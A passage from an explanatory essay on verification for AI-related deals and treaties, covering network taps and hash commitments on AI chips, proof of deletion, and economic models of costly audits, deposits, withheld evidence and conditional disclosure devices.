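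1. The verifier installs network taps on the cables that connect groups of AI chips to the outside. A tap copies all traffic and hashes it.
2. Only the hashes leave the data centre. The prover sees them too and recalculates them to make sure the taps are not leaking secrets.
3. The prover keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, along with a record of what each part was for.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers in the same building.
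5. Computers trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party repeat the calculations separately. They release a result only if they all agree.

A prover that cannot supply data matching a hash fails at once. If repeating a calculation gives a different result, that leads to an investigation, since the cause could be a technical fault. Reproducing a model's output exactly requires knowing the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the work was divided among the chips and how many requests the chips processed together.

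Random samples are enough because the prover must commit to everything before learning which parts the verifier will check. Unlike a seller who chooses which documents to upload, the prover cannot prepare the evidence afterwards.

### Hardware that nobody declared

Cankaya assumes that the monitored chips connect to the outside only through the taps, which guards, cameras and inspections have to ensure. Signals could still escape by other routes, such as radio waves or the power lines. Cankaya considers it more realistic to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to block them completely. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a 4-gigabyte model would take about a year.

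The taps record nothing about chips outside the monitored area, so somebody has to find a country's secret data centres by other means. Gloria Z calls this the problem of completeness and points out that it also affects known machines. An operator could run one attested virtual machine for the auditor and a second, unmonitored one on the same server. If the operator of a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors hid 1% of its capacity in this way, they could exceed the strict limit on training in MIRI's proposed treaty in roughly 100 days.

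A treaty may be able to tolerate small violations, because training a powerful model takes a lot of hardware. But one copy of the model on a memory stick is enough to make the claim that there is no other copy false. The taps would also have to be in place before the seller finished the model, since they cannot detect anything that left the building earlier.

A verifier can show that nothing is left on a single machine, though. Cankaya describes filling the machine's entire memory and storage with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces under a time limit. If the verifier knows the machine's capacity and no other machine can help it answer, a correct and fast response shows that it has no room for a hidden file. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. A buyer could use this method to confirm that the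 seller had deleted the model from a particular server, but it would not detect a copy on a server the seller had never mentioned.

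## Random checks, deposits and withheld evidence

The verifier in MIRI's treaty design repeats only a random sample of a data centre's calculations, since repeating all of them would take about as much hardware as the data centre has. Checking private inputs can be expensive too. If two accountants charge $20,000 to examine a seller's books, checking every seller may cost more than the buyers and sellers gain from the sales. A mediator can save money by not checking reports that nobody has a reason to fake. It can also check the others only some of the time and make anyone it catches lying pay a penalty.

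### Which reports to check

Economists call this problem costly verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a firm that raises money for a project. Only the firm knows what the project earned, unless it pays for an audit. The firm and the investor agree in advance which results call for an audit. The firm must pay the investor the same amount for all other results, because otherwise it would report whichever result required the smallest payment. The firm will ask for an audit only if its payment to the investor plus the cost of the audit is less than this fixed amount.

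Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. A firm that owes 60 and has earned 90 pays 60 without an audit. A firm that claims it earned only 40 is audited and pays less. The investor checks low reports because a borrower gains by understating its income. A mediator dealing with a seller should check high reports instead, since the seller gains by exaggerating.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies several applicants competing for one good. It assumes that nobody pays for the good and that a check always reveals the truth. For example, a foundation has one grant, and each of three applicants knows what her own project is worth to the foundation. A check costs 10. The foundation names a favoured applicant, Ana, and sets a threshold of 40 for the value of each other applicant's project minus the cost of a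 check.

| Ana reports | Beth reports | Carla reports | What the foundation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 30 | Gives Ana the grant without a check, since 45 − 10 and 30 − 10 are both below 40 |
| 15 | 70 | 30 | Checks Beth and gives her the grant if her report is true |
| 85 | 70 | 30 | Checks Ana and gives her the grant if her report is true |

Beth cannot win by exaggerating, because any report high enough to win leads to a check. The foundation saves money on checks but sometimes funds a worse project. In the first row, Beth's project would have been worth 20 more than Ana's, even after the cost of a check. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is of this kind or a random mixture of such rules. An applicant whose claims are expensive to check is more likely to be the favoured applicant. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) explains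 that with only one applicant, the best rule depends on a single threshold.

The parties to a sale can use this result to decide how the price should depend on the report. If every extra dollar of reported revenue raises the price, every seller has a reason to exaggerate. But if the price depends only on whether revenue reached $2 million, the mediator doesn't need to check sellers who say it did not.

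### The size of the deposit

In Townsend's loan, the investor always audits a low report. Townsend then shows that random audits can be better, which he calls a major criticism of his first scheme. If an audit is certain and a liar loses everything, lying is much worse than honesty. The investor can therefore audit a little less often without tempting anyone to lie. Harsher penalties allow rarer audits, but the investor can never stop auditing completely.

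In the model of Stephenson and colleagues, the seller of an invention could earn 0.8·w alone or sell it for 0.9 times the reported value. No sale takes place if the buyer's agent cannot inspect the invention, but the same reasoning can make a sale possible. The seller puts down a deposit D, and the mediator checks each report with probability p. A seller caught lying keeps the invention but loses the sale and the deposit.

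1. An honest seller receives 0.9·w.
2. A seller who claims the maximum value of 1 escapes a check with probability 1 − p and receives 0.9. Otherwise, the seller is left with 0.8·w − D. On average, the lie brings 0.9·(1 − p) + p·(0.8·w − D).
3. Honesty pays at least as well if D is at least (0.9·(1 − p) − (0.9 − 0.8·p)·w)/p.
4. This amount is largest when w is zero, because the owner of a worthless invention has the most to gain from calling it perfect. The deposit therefore has to satisfy

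D ≥ 0.9·(1 − p)/p

Smaller exaggerations carry the same penalty but bring less money, so this deposit deters them too. The last column of the table is based on an assumed cost of 0.2 per check.

| Chance of a check | Smallest deposit | Deposit if the best invention is worth $1 million | Average cost of checks per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1 | $89.1 million | 0.002 |
| 10% | 8.1 | $8.1 million | 0.02 |
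| 50% | 0.9 | $900,000 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | $100,000 | 0.18 |

The average sale creates a gain of 0.1, so at this price the mediator could not afford to check half of all sellers. Checking one in ten would leave 80% of the gain.

An honest seller gets the deposit back but cannot use the money in the meantime. At 10% annual interest, locking up 8.1 costs about 0.016 for a week and 0.068 for a month. A seller whose invention is worth 0.5 gains only 0.05 from the sale, which is less than the cost of the month-long lock-up. If k is the interest on one unit of money over the lock-up period and c is the cost of a check, the total cost is lowest when the mediator checks a fraction p = √(0.9·k/c) of sellers. With c = 0.2, the mediator should check about 9% of sellers for a week-long lock-up and 19% for a month-long one.

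Lying can also be expensive without checks, for instance when a seller has to stage transactions. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) mentions an example by Kartik in which the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, so small lies cost almost nothing. If exaggerating by d costs 2·d² and each unit of exaggeration adds 0.9 to the price, the seller's best exaggeration is 0.225. This costs about 0.1, as much as the average gain from a sale. Nobody gets that money back, whereas a deposit wastes much less.

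### Honest sellers who fail a check

A check can also go wrong. Suppose that 2% of checks on honest sellers wrongly find a lie. If the mediator checks one report in ten, an honest seller has a 0.2% chance of losing the sale and the deposit of 8.1. On average, this costs the seller 0.0162 in lost deposits. Selling instead of keeping the invention brings an extra 0.1·w, or 0.0998·w after allowing for sales lost to false alarms. Taking part is therefore worthwhile only if

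0.0998·w ≥ 0.0162

Honest sellers whose inventions are worth less than about 0.16 stay out. Because these inventions are worth little, their absence reduces the total gain from trade by less than 3%.

Checking less often makes this slightly worse, because the deposit must be larger. At p = 1%, the cut-off rises to 0.18. If p stays at 10% but more than about 12% of checks on honest sellers go wrong, even the owner of the best invention stays out.

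A better solution is to make the deposit proportional to the report. At p = 10%, the mediator could require nine times the price. The owner of an invention worth 0.1 would deposit 0.81 instead of 8.1. False alarms would cost an honest seller 0.0162·w on average, which is always less than the gain from selling, so nobody would stay out. Liars would not benefit, since a higher claim requires a larger deposit. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) also notes that fines may have to be higher if they cannot depend on the outcome.

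Checks can also miss lies. If the accountants detect only half of all false accounts, a 10% chance of a check gives a liar only a 5% chance of getting caught, and the largest deposit rises from 8.1 to 17.1. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) examines group decisions in which a liar who gets caught receives only what they would have received by being honest. This is enough to remove any gain from lying when checks are perfect, but when checks can miss lies, a liar never does worse than if they had been honest and sometimes does better.

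The parties should also decide in advance who receives a forfeited deposit. A buyer who would receive it could profit by supplying test cases with wrong answers, so the money should go to someone who cannot influence the check.

A dishonest operator working with the seller could interfere with the random draw by switching the enclave off whenever the draw calls for a check, then restarting it to get a new draw. The mediator can prevent this by basing the draw on a public random number that appears only after the seller has committed to a report. Restarting the enclave would then lead to the same draw.

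Deposits are unnecessary for claims a seller has no reason to falsify. *Audited Auctions* (2026) studies auctions in which honest bidding is the best strategy even without audits, so a penalty only affects which bidders take part. A deposit would also serve no purpose in Myerson's plan, because the risk of cancellation already keeps reports honest.

### Sellers who cannot afford the deposit

An inventor with $90,000 in savings wants to sell an invention worth $500,000 for $450,000. At a 10% chance of a check, the inventor would need a deposit of about $4 million. A $90,000 deposit is enough if the mediator checks more often. The required probability is the price divided by the price plus the deposit, here 450/540, or five checks in every six sales. The sale creates a gain of $100,000, so checking at that rate is worthwhile only if each check costs less than $120,000.

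A lender could provide the deposit, but a deposit deters lying only if the inventor would suffer from losing it. An inventor who could escape the debt through bankruptcy would be risking the lender's money. The lender would therefore want to check the invention, which costs as much as having the mediator check it.

The other possibility is to reduce the reward for lying. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) considers applicants competing for a prize when the winner can lose only a limited amount for a false claim. With many applicants, the best rule puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds a fraction of those below it, and draws the winner at random. Applicants above the threshold can't improve their chances by claiming more. Because the penalty is small, the rule sometimes gives the prize to a weaker applicant.

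### Payment by later results

Some claims are hard to check before a sale but obvious afterwards. If the buyer can measure what the invention earns, the seller can receive a share of it. Suppose the buyer pays a fixed fee of 0.1 plus 70% of the invention's measured value, w. The seller has no chance to lie, because the payment doesn't depend on anything it reports. Every seller receives at least the 0.8·w it could get alone. The buyer and seller each gain 0.05 on average, the same as when the buyer's agent could inspect the invention.

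A lower share requires a higher fee, and the fee attracts sellers of poor inventions. At 60%, the fee has to be 0.2 to attract the best sellers, and the buyer only breaks even. Below 60%, no terms work, because the uncertain value the seller gives up is more than half of what the buyer gains. The earlier calculation ruled out any trade under that condition.

But with payment by results, the buyer is the one tempted to lie, because it knows how much the invention earned and would pay less by reporting less. The buyer is in the position of Townsend's firm, so the seller would want to check low reports. The two sides may also disagree about which income counts. If the buyer sells the invention as part of a larger product, somebody has to decide how much of the price belongs to the invention.

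The buyer and seller may also disagree about whether the buyer made enough effort. A buyer who keeps 30 cents of each dollar would not spend 40 cents on advertising that brings in a dollar. The seller may then complain that the buyer neglected the invention, while the buyer says the invention was poor. Using a measure that an attested data feed can supply, such as payments into a particular account, would settle how much money came in but not who was to blame for low revenue.

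*Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) avoids these disputes by assuming that the seller can inspect the buyer's true value and actual sales in the next period at no cost. It studies settings such as auctions of scarce warehouse space. Its payment rule performs well in the worst case, even if the seller does not know how likely each value is.

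The return of a deposit can also depend on later events, so a deposit suits the claim that the seller has sold no other copy of the model. Suppose a secret second sale would bring $500,000, and the buyer has a 20% chance of discovering it within two years. To deter the sale, the deposit must be at least $2.5 million. At 10% interest a year, locking up this amount for two years costs about $500,000, as much as the second sale would bring. Keeping the deposit in an account that pays interest would reduce this cost, and better detection would allow a smaller deposit.

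### Missing evidence as the worst case

A seller who cannot forge documents can still leave some out. Suppose a seller's model is worth $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 or $100,000 to the buyer, each with equal probability. An independent laboratory has tested the model and given the seller a signed report of its value. The seller may show the report or keep it secret, and the buyer pays what it expects the model to be worth.

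If no seller showed a report, the buyer would pay the average of $60,000. The owners of the two best models would do better by showing their reports. Once they do, the buyer has reason to think that a seller who shows no report has a worse model.

| Models whose owners stay silent | Price without a report | Who now gains by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $60,000 | Owners of models worth $80,000 and $100,000 |
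| $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 | $40,000 | Owners of models worth $60,000 |
| $20,000 and $40,000 | $30,000 | Owners of models worth $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) traces the argument to work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. A mediator can skip the intermediate steps by treating missing evidence as the worst case. The program would value a model without a report at $20,000, and both parties could read this rule before taking part. The mediator could also count every month without a bank statement as having no revenue.

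Unravelling occurs by itself only if the buyer reacts to small differences in quality. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a good seller may not mind being confused with a worse one if the buyer chooses only whether to buy. Shishkin et al. give an example in which quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the buyer purchases a product with an add-on only if she expects a quality of at least ¾. When the seller earns nothing from the product alone, all sellers with a quality of ½ or more can prove only that their quality is at least ½. The average quality in this group is ¾, so she buys both from all of them. If she knew the exact quality, she would refuse the add-on from half of them.

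The same example has another equilibrium, the best one for the buyer, in which every seller reveals the exact quality. A mediator that follows the worst-case rule would favour this equilibrium. It would treat "at least ½" as exactly ½ and advise against the add-on, so a seller with better quality would have to prove it.

The rule works only if the mediator has a list of the evidence that should exist. A mediator can detect that the August statement is missing, but not that the seller has an account at a bank the seller never mentioned. The rule is useless for checking the claim that the seller has sold no other copy, because the mediator would have to assume a second sale every time.

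### Sellers who have nothing to show

Unravelling also fails if some honest sellers have no evidence. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, credits Ronald Dye's 1985 paper with starting the research on this case.

Suppose again that there are five possible values, but that the laboratory has tested only half of the models. Sellers of untested models do not know their value, and nobody else can tell whether a seller has a report. If the buyer pays x when a seller shows no report, sellers whose reports give a value below x will hide them.

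If the owners of models worth $20,000 and $40,000 hide their reports, 70% of all sellers are silent. They consist of the 50% without a report, whose models are worth $60,000 on average, and 10% from each of the two hiding groups. The price without a report is therefore

x = (0.5·60,000 + 0.1·20,000 + 0.1·40,000)/0.7 ≈ $51,400

This is an equilibrium. A seller with a $40,000 model gains $11,400 by hiding its report, while one with a $60,000 model does better by showing it. Sellers without reports receive, on average, $8,600 less than their models are worth, because the buyer can't distinguish them from sellers who are hiding reports.

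Treating missing evidence as the worst case would stop sellers from hiding evidence, but it would hurt untested sellers much more. The mediator would offer them $20,000. If they could earn 80% of the model's value on their own, as in the sale of the invention, they would expect $48,000 without the sale and would refuse the offer. Untested sellers make up half of the potential sellers, so half would leave the market.

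The mediator could instead try to find out whether a report exists. For example, the laboratory could keep a register of the models it has been asked to test, and the mediator could look up the seller's model. The seller's silence would then be suspicious only if the model was listed. A seller could still test the model privately and go to the laboratory only after getting a good result.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that this freedom can harm the party that has it. In their model, a sender publicly commits to one test, but can then run more in private and choose which results to show. If the other side is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests are possible, and the sender would be tempted to select results after its ideal test, the sender always does worse than if it could commit to running only one test. A seller may therefore benefit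 from letting the mediator run the only test.

Sellers can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. In Escudé's model, the sender secretly chooses what to investigate. If it can prove sufficiently good news, it reveals everything it finds, but it may choose to remain ignorant of some facts. Escudé finds that the other side does best when only conclusive proof of the best case is verifiable, because the sender then has a reason to find out the whole truth. A mediator could adopt this rule by ignoring partial evidence. However, Escudé assumes that investigating is free, and a small company may not be able to afford a conclusive test.

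### Disclosure on conditions

A party may have reason to hide even good evidence, since the other side could exploit it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a party would lose all its gains from a deal if the other side knew everything. It finds that this party can be worse off with evidence it can disclose than with no evidence.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and the first country offers to divide the disputed territory. The second country could let inspectors see that its army is strong, but it refuses because they would also learn where it is vulnerable to a surprise attack. If the first country thinks a strong army is sufficiently unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war.

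The second country would accept the inspection if it were sure that the first would not exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give each party a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device before acting. The simplest version works as follows.

1. It checks whether the other party has submitted the agreed device.
2. If so, it discloses its owner's private information and carries out its part of the agreement.
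3. If not, it discloses nothing to that party and takes the action that punishes it most.

A device that prepared a surprise attack would fail the first check and never learn where to strike. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices with these checks can support any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least as much as it could expect while the others punished it.

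In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) examined devices that can make conditional commitments but cannot prove private information. She found that the possible outcomes must also satisfy the incentive constraint. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this constraint because they assume that every disclosure is verified, so a party can withhold its information but cannot misreport it.

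Verification makes a considerable difference in the earlier dispute over a pie of 100, where half of the parties were strong. With verified disclosure, equally matched parties could take 50 each, and a strong party could take 70 from a weak one. Strong parties would expect 60 and weak ones 40, which is more than either would get from fighting, so no dispute would end in a fight. Without verification, a weak party could also expect 60 by claiming to be strong, so even the best mediator had to let one dispute in eight end in a fight.

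Devices that recognise only exact copies of themselves are impractical, because two developers would rarely write identical programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that runs the other party's program to see whether it will disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes them do so at the same time. A cheater can exploit these moments, but gains at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. With ε = 1%, the limit is about 2% of that payoff.

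The programs must be open to inspection, which could expose the secrets stored in them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code. The copies report only what the devices have decided, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything the other side has refused to disclose. An enclave could serve as this box.

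DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for such agreements. Agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments, and may disagree about which of several efficient outcomes is fair.

An enclave would not satisfy the assumption that disclosures are true, because an owner can give an agent a false revenue figure. If nobody can check the figure, the incentive constraint in Forges's result applies again.
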